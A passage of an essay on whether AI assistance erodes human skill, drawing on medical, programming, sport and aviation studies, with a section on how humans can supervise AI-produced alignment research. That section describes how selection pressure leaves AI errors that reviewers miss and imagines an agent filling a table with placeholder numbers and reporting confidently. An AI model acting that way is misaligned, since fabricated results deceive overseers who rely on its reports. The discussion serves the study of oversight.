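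Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, and the experienced ones did their final examinations an average of about four months after their AI-assisted ones. Their performance could have dipped and recovered in that time. The final phase was also a long stretch of unaided work, so doctors who had got rusty could recover during the measurement, and their later examinations could hide a poor start. If skill returns through ordinary work, that is more reassuring for a clinic that gives up its AI than for one that keeps it and needs its doctors to notice when the AI fails.

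The Norwegian result also provides little evidence about heavy dependence. The experienced doctors found no more with the software than without it, and some doctors disliked its alarm sounds, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The measurement has two other weaknesses. Doctors judged the size of each polyp by eye, and the less experienced ones were still gaining general experience. Their average examination in the last phase came nearly a year and a half after their average one in the first, so ordinary learning could have masked a loss of skill.

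A longer study in Japan found no decline either. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it put detection software in half its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at unaided examinations, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

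*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the study reassuring but notes that it covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also contrasts the Japanese results with a decline found in a Polish study, and mistakenly says the decline was worst among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study had no inexperienced doctors.

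*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, but an unmeasured difference between the patients might. Either way, the adenoma detection rate counts tiny and dangerous growths equally, so a doctor's rate could hold steady while their ability to find dangerous growths got worse. Scoring researchers on unaided tasks will have the same problem if ten small slips count for more than one fatal error.

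There is little clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one.

### Accountants, lawyers and call-centre staff

The clearest loss of skill is among people who had stopped doing the work entirely. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. Accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years lost access to it and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

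Although the system was not AI, it still left the accountants without practice, which is what matters here. Ten years is far longer than most retention intervals in the experimental literature, and routine accounting procedures resemble the multi-step sequences that people tend to forget. The study therefore supports the prediction that total disuse over many years destroys procedural skill. It gives no rate of loss. It also concerns only performing the tasks, so the accountants might still have been able to spot an implausible balance sheet.

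Some other professionals did better without AI after working with it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers. Some had AI help with drafting, and all later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than juniors who hadn't used it. Autor and colleagues think that AI helped some juniors learn faster but took the place of learning for others.

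Call-centre staff kept some of what they had gained, too. In a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Yao also describes, workers who had been using an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its occasional outages than they had before they got it. Speed is only part of the job, and three months or a few outages can't show what happens after years. But these results do show that working with AI need not weaken unaided performance, at least when the person still writes the draft or talks to the customer, whereas the accountants' software left them no comparable work.

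### Learning something new with AI

People often cite a randomised trial by Anthropic researchers as evidence of deskilling. According to Scientific American, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards about what they had learned, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

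The task required a Python library, a collection of ready-made code, that the engineers had not used before. The quiz measured how well they had learned it, so the engineers with AI had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. A test of ordinary Python before and after the task would probably have shown no change in either group. The trial is evidence of never-skilling in otherwise competent people.

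The result still matters for experienced researchers because they keep having to learn new methods. Someone who has analysed data for twenty years and lets AI handle their first project with an unfamiliar statistical technique may finish it without learning how the technique fails. The weak scores on diagnosing errors are the most worrying part, because people who supervise AI have to find its errors. But the trial had only about 26 people in each group. It also tested them after a single task, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up by the third or fourth project.

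How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Yao reports that engineers who asked the AI for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug their code scored far lower. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious or able ones may simply have asked more questions. A much larger school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, also summarised by Yao, varied the tool's design. High-school students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher marks in maths practice but 17% lower marks in exams without AI. Students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, and their exam marks did not suffer.

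Training with AI may even help later unaided work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with detection software did better on quality measures in their later independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study compared only six doctors, though, so the result could easily reflect differences between them rather than in their training. A marker on the screen may also teach a beginner what an adenoma looks like, which a finished block of code doesn't do for a programmer.

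### Programmers followed for years

Most of these experiments lasted between one session and a few months. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. That period includes the launches of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022. Some of the users also reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose finals ban AI and are supervised in person.

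Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for a pattern that AI use would be likely to leave in people's practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries to fix bugs. Practice shifted towards this pattern among people who joined in the years around the two launches, although the timing of the shift did not closely match either launch date.

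Among users with no link to the two competitions, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. A one-standard-deviation difference in the pattern corresponded to about 18 fewer rating points gained after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached the competitions, the difference in gains was smaller and not statistically significant. Among those who had joined in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, a bigger shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores in the AI-free finals (p = 0.055).

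Yao suggests that people use AI in two ways. Some have it do the practice for them, while others use it for hints and checks but still do the work. The first group rarely gets through qualifying rounds that ban AI, so most programmers who reach the finals belong to the second. This fits the results, but other explanations might too. Programmers who have improved also solve problems at the first attempt, and contest scores belong to teams rather than individuals. Codeforces ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided skill too, because nobody supervises its contests. If heavy AI users also got help there, their ratings would overstate what they could do alone, and the true loss would be larger than 18 points.

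The study concerns young people who are still building their skill, and a slower rise in rating is not a decline. Its most useful lesson for experienced researchers is that two people can produce equally polished work with AI but differ greatly in what they can do without it. Their ordinary work won't show which of them is more skilled unaided. This is a good reason to score unaided tasks, even if the practice turns out to do little to preserve skill.

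### Giving up sooner

People can also do worse without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 participants, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI help. When they then had to work alone, they were more likely to give up and did significantly worse than people who had not had the help.

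These trials assigned the AI at random, so they are much better evidence of cause than the Polish before-and-after comparison. They are weaker evidence of deskilling, because adults don't forget how to read a passage during an experiment. Liu proposes that AI gets people used to immediate answers, which makes them less willing to work through a difficulty. Alternatively, people who lose a helpful tool may feel discouraged or cheated, in which case the effect might fade once they got used to working alone. The trials do not show how long the effect lasts, or whether it is as strong in professionals working on problems they care about.

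There are hints that professionals also make less use of abilities they still have when they have or expect help from AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography study in which doctors became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Yao describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving.

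Reduced persistence would be a particular problem in research, where a hard bug or proof may take hours of failed attempts. It would also make low scores in unaided practice harder to interpret, because a researcher who abandons a sampled task after forty minutes may have lost the skill or only the patience. Recording when and why people stopped would help distinguish the two.

### Loss, failure to learn and reduced effort

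None of these studies measured how well researchers do research without AI. The closest evidence comes from trials with programmers, whose work overlaps with much of modern science, and from self-reports by Anthropic's staff, who took no test. Records of AI use can't fill this gap because, as Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, they capture tasks and outputs but not whether people are becoming more capable on their own. Fan proposes linking such records, with users' consent, to independent tests, while varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Laboratories that want to detect deskilling would also need scores from before their staff began to delegate heavily, and it may already be too late for many of them to collect these.

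In these findings, only the accountants clearly lost a skill they once had, and they lost it after more than a decade without practice. The fall in Poland may also be a loss of skill, but a change in patients or in attention explains it at least as easily, and no similar fall appeared in Norway or Japan.

The engineers in Anthropic's trial and the students in Bastani's failed to learn something new. The Codeforces users' slower progress is probably the same kind of result, although Yao had to infer who used AI. These results are a warning to students and anyone entering an unfamiliar field, but they don't show that an established skill is fading.

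Liu's experiments show people doing less with abilities they still have, and the same may be true of the Polish doctors. If so, the doctors might recover as soon as someone gives them a reason to look carefully, without the repeated practice needed to relearn a forgotten method. A simple test would be to offer people a reward for accuracy, or warn them that the material contains errors, just before an unaided task. If their scores recover immediately, they had not lost the skill.

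## Whether doing research keeps the ability to judge it

Most of the evidence on deskilling concerns doing a task, not judging it. Unaided practice protects judging skill only if doing research helps people judge it. That premise combines four claims:

1. People who do a kind of research from time to time remain able to do it.
2. People who do it judge it better than people who only read and talk about it.
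3. What they gain from a practice session lasts into later reviews of work they didn't do.
4. The gain covers the errors that AI systems make as well as those that people make.

Studies of skill decay give some evidence that occasional practice preserves performance, although mostly for physical procedures. The rest of the argument has less support, and some evidence goes against it.

### People who play and people who watch

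Some people watch sport for a living without playing it, which allows a fairly clean comparison of doing with watching. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed video clips of free shots to ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, from 0.43 to 1.62 seconds into the throw. Viewers then said that the ball would go in, that it would miss, or that they didn't know. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

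| Group | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The players also knew sooner. Their correct answers outnumbered their "don't knows" after 0.57 seconds, while the ball was still in the thrower's hand, so they must have been reading the thrower's body. Coaches and journalists reached that point at 0.71 seconds, and novices at 0.78 seconds, just as the ball left the hand.

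Coaches and journalists were no more accurate than novices, though so small a study could have missed a difference. They seem to have made more predictions than novices and more wrong ones, but the difference in wrong predictions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). If years of supervising AI had the same effect on researchers, they would grow more confident about spotting flaws without getting better at it.

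In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues sent magnetic pulses into the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded while people watched clips. In both players and expert watchers (coaches and journalists), the muscles responded more to basketball shots than to football kicks. Only the players showed an extra response, at a particular moment, to shots that were going to miss. Watching basketball had apparently changed how the coaches and journalists responded to it without giving them what they needed to tell a bad throw from a good one.

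Judging research is very different from predicting free throws. A reviewer of a finished analysis has the code, the data and several hours, and the report contains no cue like the angle of a player's wrist. The players' advantage over the coaches and journalists also disappeared in the longest clips, when the ball was almost at the basket. If research works the same way, doing it should matter most for judging unfinished work, such as whether a half-built experiment is likely to run into problems, and less for judging results that anyone can check.

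The groups may also have differed from the start, since people who are good at judging throws are more likely to become professionals. And the study can't show what happens to players who stop playing. Researchers who delegate resemble retired players more than journalists, because they once did the work, and they may remain good at judging it long after they stop doing it.

### Learning to judge through conversation

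Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists of science at Cardiff University, argue that people can become competent judges of a field without practising in it. They attribute this to interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialism, gained through long immersion in conversation with its practitioners. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Scientists on review committees and managers of large projects regularly judge specialisms they have never practised, and Collins and Evans think interactional expertise explains how they do it. Collins is an example, having spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves without doing their physics.

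Collins, Evans and their co-workers tested the idea with an imitation game. A judge from some group puts written questions to two hidden people, one a real member and the other pretending, and tries to tell which is which. Judges had trouble detecting colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally, but easily detected people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it. Collins and Evans argue that this is because colour-blind people have spent their lives among others who talk about colour, while few people hear much talk about perfect pitch. In 2006, Collins took the test himself, answering questions about gravitational-wave physics alongside a physicist from the field. Of nine gravitational-wave researchers who read both sets of answers, seven couldn't decide and two thought Collins was the physicist.

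This is a serious challenge to the premise, because if talking with practitioners is enough, a laboratory could protect judging skill with seminars and skip the unaided tasks. But the game measures whether someone's answers sound like an expert's. A colour-blind person can talk convincingly about ripe tomatoes and still mistake a green one for a ripe one. Nobody asked Collins to find the mistake in a flawed paper on gravitational waves, which is what a supervising researcher has to do. The coaches and journalists in the basketball study might well have passed as players in a written test, yet they predicted shots about as well as novices.

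Research by AI systems widens the gap between being able to talk about research and being able to judge it, because language models are very good at sounding like experts. A reviewer who judges arguments by whether they sound right will approve many bad ones.

Interactional expertise also depends on talking with people who do the work. Collins and Evans argue that a field's language grows out of its practice and that outsiders learn it from practitioners. If everyone in a laboratory delegated, people would eventually be learning from colleagues who hadn't done the work either. So even if Collins and Evans are right, some unaided work has to continue, but their account weakens the case for making everyone do it. A laboratory might get most of the benefit from a few people who practise a lot and spend time with the others.

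### Whether supervision builds its own skill

The paradox of supervision that worried Anthropic's staff assumes that checking Claude's code draws on the skill of writing code. Supervising might instead exercise a skill of its own. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, raises this as a possibility: delegation can reduce people's practice at carrying out tasks while their competence as supervisors develops. The remark belongs to a general framework in which today's way of dividing work between people and AI changes what each can do tomorrow. Heydari writes this as

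X(t+1) = F(X(t), I(t), ε)

where X is the current state, including everyone's skills and habits, I is the arrangement of the work, and ε is chance. An organisation can change I overnight, but X takes longer to follow. Handing a task back to a person doesn't immediately restore the skill to do it.

Heydari's paper includes a computer model of a workflow with several specialised stages, in which scarce human review builds the reviewers' expertise. That learning is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that review teaches people to review. The paper does not measure supervisory competence in real people.

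Still, the assumption is plausible, partly because supervisors see much more work. A researcher who takes a month over each analysis completes twelve a year. A supervisor might check two hundred, and if a tenth of them are flawed, they get twenty chances to learn what a flawed analysis looks like. Supervisors also see how a particular AI system tends to fail, which nobody learns by working alone.

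People learn from errors only when they find out about them. A reviewer who approves code that crashes soon learns of the mistake, but one who approves a subtly flawed analysis and sees nothing go wrong becomes a little more confident in a method of checking that has just failed. Supervision should therefore build people's skill at spotting errors that come to light anyway, but may weaken their judgment where errors stay hidden. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about people who approve one request after another, and a tired supervisor learns less even from visible errors.

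Unaided work tends to expose some errors. A researcher who fits a model by hand and gets an impossible coefficient has to find out why before going further. But a supervisor could learn similar lessons by reviewing old analyses with known flaws and then reading what the flaws were. If that works as well, it would preserve the ability to judge research with much less work than doing whole tasks.

### Ten minutes of manual control

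The most direct evidence that doing a task improves later supervision comes from a flight simulator. In one experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, non-pilots steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The participants had to catch any engine malfunctions the automation missed. They caught about 32% of these, but had detected more than 75% of malfunctions when they watched the gauges without automation. The drop in detection was apparent after about 20 minutes.

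Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, then tested whether a short return to manual control would help. Participants worked through three 30-minute sessions. One group took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, participants took over only if their monitoring had been poor up to then. Other participants left the gauges automated throughout, for comparison. Everyone caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the gauges were automated again, both groups that had taken over caught significantly more failures than before.

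Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a US Navy report, includes two earlier papers by overlapping teams on an experiment with the same design and 18 participants. One reports that participants detected about 35% of failures before the manual period and an average of 62% after it. The other reports that in the first ten minutes back under automation, those who had taken over caught 60% of failures and the comparison group caught roughly 30%, but the difference shrank over the remaining half hour. These figures don't quite fit together, because a group that started at 60% and averaged 62% can't have declined much, so it is hard to say how fast the benefit faded. In a follow-up, participants who took over twice, once in each of two sessions, stayed above their earlier level for longer. Experienced pilots started at a higher level and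 also improved after a manual period.

The detection rate nearly doubled after ten minutes of practice, but the participants can't have been recovering a lost skill, because people don't forget how to read a gauge in 40 minutes. More likely, the manual period made them pay attention again or reminded them how often engines failed. The comparison group had no interruption of any kind, so a break or a warning might also have helped.

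Participants who took over the gauges looked for malfunctions rather than operating the engine, and they did the same afterwards as supervisors. The closest equivalent for a researcher would be to review a paper without AI help, not to write one. The experiment therefore supports regular unaided checking, but it supports unaided research only indirectly.

According to Morrison's report, a paper on the same project mentions an older finding by Wickens and Kessel that people detect faults better while they control a system themselves. Together, these results make a good case for doing something active shortly before an important review, but they give no reason to expect that an afternoon of unaided statistics will help anyone catch an error three months later.

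### Errors that look right to reviewers

Even if practice preserves a researcher's ability to catch human mistakes, AI systems may make different ones. The most detailed version of this objection concerns alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments without intending to deceive. Much of alignment research consists of what the paper calls fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. Reviewers can all miss the same error in such work because they share a blind spot.

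Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect this problem to be worse with AI-produced research than with human research. Unaided practice can help most with an error that falls outside all four, so that error comes first.

Suppose an AI agent reports that a new model answers 70.5% of 1,000 test questions correctly. Nothing in the write-up shows that 300 of the questions had leaked into the training data. The model gets 95% of those right and only 60% of the others, so 60% is the better estimate of how it would do on new questions. People make this mistake too, and someone who has recently built a test set by hand will remember how easily duplicates get in and ask how the agent looked for them. Reading about leaks may be enough to know to ask this, but doing the work probably makes people more likely to ask it on a busy day.

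**Errors that survive because reviewers miss them.** The first of the four reasons is optimisation pressure. When training or repeated revision rewards work that reviewers accept, most of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers don't notice. Suppose an agent's early drafts contain 100 arithmetic slips and 100 unfair comparisons, in which a new method beats an old one only because nobody tuned the old one. Reviewers catch 90% of the slips and 10% of the unfair comparisons. Once the agent has learned to avoid everything reviewers catch, 10 slips and 90 unfair comparisons remain. At the same rates, reviewers will catch only 18% of these remaining errors, compared with half of the original ones.

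Reviewers would then find about half an extra error in the remaining 100 if practice raised their detection of slips from 90% to 95%, but nine more if it raised their detection of unfair comparisons from 10% to 20%. Unaided work could plausibly help them detect unfair comparisons, because a researcher who has tuned the old method by hand knows roughly what score it should reach. The gain might not last, though. If the agent keeps learning from what reviewers accept, its errors will increasingly be of the kinds that the better-trained reviewers still miss.

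Reviewers of human work use shortcuts that are usually sound. For example, a colleague who handles a difficult derivation correctly has probably loaded the right data file. But an AI agent might make an error no person would make. It might get the derivation right and then, when the file fails to load, fill the table with placeholder numbers and write up the results just as confidently. Unaided practice could even hurt here, since it refreshes a researcher's sense of where people go wrong, and an AI's serious errors may be elsewhere. Experience of supervising AI, with its failures revealed afterwards, seems a better preparation. This is the best argument for Heydari's possibility.

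Suppose an agent supports a safety claim with an argument of 3,000 steps, and a very careful reviewer misjudges one step in a thousand. The chance that the reviewer judges every step correctly is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. No realistic amount of practice changes this much. Proof-checking software can help if someone can write the argument formally, but a person still has to judge whether the proven statement is the one that matters. Unaided work on smaller proofs might preserve that ability. It might also help researchers admit when they can no longer follow an argument.

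If five human analysts each have an independent 10% chance of making a certain mistake, all five will make it in about one in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one AI model, with the same weights and training data, could all make it in nearly 10% of cases, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Apart from any effect on the researcher's skill, doing a randomly chosen task by hand helps because it provides a result that didn't come from the model. But if researchers do one task in forty by hand, most of the shared errors will be in the tasks they didn't do.

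Bowkis and colleagues also worry that people or agents may combine correct results into an overconfident overall assessment. Ten sound experiments can each find no sign of a dangerous behaviour and still share the same untested assumption. Practice on individual experiments won't exercise the skill of weighing their results together, so the pool of tasks would have to include whole assessments, which are slow to write and very hard to score.

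The objection is an argument about what is likely to happen, so a laboratory can't use it to estimate how common each kind of error will be. Unaided practice would address the main problem if most serious flaws are leaked test sets and unfair comparisons, but only a small part of it if most are mistakes unlike those people make and arguments people can't follow. Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on a different remedy, which is training agents to do fuzzy tasks reliably. This could be done by getting good behaviour on easier tasks to carry over to harder ones, or through scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't check alone. They expect both approaches to be difficult.

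### An experiment on researchers

A randomised trial could test the premise directly. The participants would be researchers who used to do their own data analysis and now delegate most of it. One group would spend four hours a month doing sampled tasks without AI, and a second would spend the same amount of time reviewing finished analyses without AI. Both would learn the right answers afterwards. A third would carry on with its usual work. Comparing the first two groups would show whether doing research has any advantage over practising review, which neither the basketball study nor the flight simulator can show.

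At the start, after six months and after a year, everyone would take a test in which they review analyses by AI agents, some sound and some flawed. Experimenters shouldn't rely only on flaws they plant by hand, because they can plant only errors they have already thought of. They could also have agents analyse simulated data for which they know the true answer. An agent's own errors would then show up as wrong conclusions, even if no reader could see where the argument failed. This method can't cover fuzzy tasks, which have no answer key, so a good result would still leave the hardest part of alignment research untested.

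Counting the flaws that people catch isn't enough, because someone who rejects everything will catch them all. Psychologists use a measure called d′ (a different quantity from the d in studies of skill decay):

d′ = z(share of flawed analyses rejected) − z(share of sound analyses rejected)

Here z converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the flawed analyses and 40% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 1.1. One who rejects 60% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones has a d′ of about 1.5, and is the better judge despite catching fewer flaws. The experimenters should calculate a separate score for each kind of error, because an overall improvement could come entirely from reviewers getting better at spotting leaked test sets, with no change on the errors that only AI systems make.

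They should also randomly vary the time between the last practice session and the test, from one day to four weeks. An advantage that appears the next day but is gone within a month would suggest alertness, as in the simulator result. One that remains after four weeks would be better evidence of judging skill. Telling everyone beforehand that the set contains errors would reduce differences in effort.

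The trial needs a group that carries on as usual. As Heydari explains, taking AI away from people shows what they can do now, but not what they could have done had they worked differently. Heydari also warns against tracking the gap between performance with and without AI. If a person's score with AI falls from 90 to 85 and their score without it falls from 80 to 70, the benefit of AI appears to grow from 10 points to 15, even though both scores have fallen. The trial should therefore compare each group's actual scores.

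Such a trial would take a lot of work. Suppose each test has 20 flawed analyses, reviewers' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. It would then need about 55 people per group, or 165 across three groups. If each test also included 20 sound analyses and each analysis took half an hour, one round of testing would take 3,300 hours. Few laboratories could do this alone, though several together might. It would take less work to check whether scores on sampled tasks predict how many canaries people catch, but able people will tend to do well on both, so a correlation wouldn't show that the practice had helped.

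A year may also be too short. If experienced researchers keep their judging skill that long without any practice, all three groups will score alike, and the trial won't show whether practice prevents later loss. Recruiting people who handed a technique to AI soon after learning it would be more informative.

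## How airlines tried to keep pilots' manual flying skill

Airlines have already tried a form of unaided practice on a large scale. Manual flying means controlling an aircraft by hand with the autopilot, and often the autothrottle, switched off. Since 2013, regulators in the United States and Europe have encouraged airlines to let pilots do more of it on ordinary passenger flights, and US rules now require some manual exercises in simulators. Supporters of this policy usually cite three accidents. The pilots handled the aircraft badly in all three, but investigators also blamed confusion, fatigue and cockpit design. In at least two, the pilots seem never to have properly learned the skills they lacked.

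### Three accidents

In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed down too much as it approached Buffalo, New York. A device called the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn the pilots of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain pulled back on the column when he should have lowered the nose, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. In *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named his response as the probable cause.

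The NTSB found that the captain had not built a good foundation in instrument flying early in his career and that nobody had adequately dealt with his continuing weaknesses, so his weak flying was apparently not due to lost skill. His response contradicted his training, and the investigators attributed it to startle and confusion. When a second device pushed the nose down to recover from the stall, he overrode it. Fatigue probably impaired both pilots, though the NTSB couldn't determine by how much. The NTSB also criticised the airspeed display, which had no amber band to show that the speed was getting low, and the industry's stall training, which had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall.

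In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus high over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the water, killing all 228 people on board. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), French investigators concluded that the disconnection had startled the co-pilots, who had no training in flying manually at high altitude. BEA (2012), a summary by the French investigation agency, lists this lack of training among the factors behind the accident. It also reports that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right emergency procedure and never recognised the stall.

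The cockpit made the stall harder to recognise. It displayed no message that the airspeed measurements had failed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. At least twice, he apparently reacted to the warning by raising the nose, and it stopped. Practice at hand-flying would have helped him control the aircraft, but it is less clear that it would have helped him interpret a warning that could sound when he did the right thing.

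In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The plane had been too high, so the pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster, but the plane began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer controlled speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

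The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the accident to the crew's mismanaged descent, the accidental loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. The contributing factors include fatigue, inadequate training in visual approaches, and inadequate descriptions of the automation in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

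Accounts differ on whether the pilot also lacked manual skill. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, told reporters that the pilot was experienced but "lacked critical manual flying skills", according to Time (2014). Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* (2014) reported that the NTSB did not attribute the crew's mistakes to a lack of competence and that the pilots' qualifications were not a factor. Both can be true, because a fully qualified pilot can have very little practice at one kind of landing. Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides on the accident. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Cox as saying that the pilot had never before attempted a visual approach in a real 777 without a glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down at the right angle.

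In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB told Asiana to change that policy to provide for more manual flight "both in training and in line operations", meaning in the simulator and on scheduled flights.

Of the three cases, Asiana best supports regular practice, because the airline's policy had kept its pilots from flying by hand. The other two better support teaching skills properly in the first place. With a poor foundation, the Colgan captain would have had little skill to maintain, and the Air France co-pilots could hardly have maintained a technique they had never been taught.

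### Testing pilots in simulators

Accidents are also a poor way to find out how skilled most pilots are. *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional safety group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), says the Asiana crash was an extreme event in a huge global industry and may not indicate any general link between practice and safety. The advisory cites instead a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots in a simulator.

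Each pilot flew a precision approach using raw data, which means working out what to do from the basic instruments without the flight director, a display that shows where to steer. Pilots of single-aisle aircraft, which make many short flights, flew the approach more accurately than pilots of widebody aircraft on long routes, who take off and land much less often. First officers on the long-haul Airbus A340 generally had more trouble than those on the short-haul A320. Beyond 2,000 or 3,000 hours, total flying time seemed to matter less than daily practice and time since flight school.

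This is evidence that regular practice matters more than accumulated experience for keeping manual skill, which gives some hope that setting aside a small share of tasks for practice could help. But the researchers didn't assign pilots to short-haul or long-haul flying, so differences in seniority or in how the two kinds of aircraft handle could explain part of the result. The study's title also attributes the loss of skill to flight deck automation, although the study mainly compares pilots who land often with pilots who land rarely, and long-haul pilots would land less often even if they flew entirely by hand.

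Casner and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about hand-flying in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, a 2014 simulator study. The airline pilots they tested had largely kept the ability to control the aircraft but had more difficulty with the thinking that manual flying requires. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites the study in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. According to the audit, pilots sometimes struggled to keep track of the aircraft's position and to recognise when an instrument system had failed.

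The two studies seem to disagree about whether hand-flying fades, perhaps because they measured different things. A pilot can hold a course less precisely than before and still fly safely, so Haslbeck and Hoermann could find a loss of accuracy in a skill that Casner and colleagues considered largely intact. Both studies also fit Arthur and colleagues' pooled research on skill decay, which found larger losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

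An older study suggests that pilots are poor judges of their own skill. In 2010, Gillen reported on 30 experienced US airline pilots who flew several manoeuvres using only basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the FAA's standard, their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs to 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Yet 80% of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's summary, the study attributed the low scores partly to a decline in skill. But nobody had tested these pilots on the same manoeuvres earlier in their careers, so the scores don't establish whether their skill had declined, or by how much.

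There are two likely reasons why pilots who said they flew by hand performed so poorly. They may have overestimated how often they did it. Or they may usually have had the flight director on, and so practised following its guidance but not the hardest part of manual flying, which is working out a flight path themselves. That would explain why take-offs, which every flight includes, went better than holding patterns.

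The auditors also describe a 2013 NASA study in which airline pilots dealt with abnormal events in a simulator. Some events were highly scripted, as in much airline training, and others were less predictable, as in real life. The researchers concluded that responses learned in training may not carry over well to real flights. Pilots who know that an engine is about to fail can rehearse the response without having to recognise the failure.

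### What regulators require and what they encourage

The FAA began its campaign for manual flying in January 2013, six months before the Asiana accident. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, cited an analysis of flight data that had found an increase in manual handling errors, but gave no figures. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually in training and on scheduled flights, such as when their workload was low.

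An alert of this kind only recommends action. Three years earlier, the NTSB had found in its Colgan report that safety alerts did not communicate critical information effectively, because airlines didn't have to document their response and nobody had to check it. The NTSB had asked the FAA to create a process for documenting airlines' responses.

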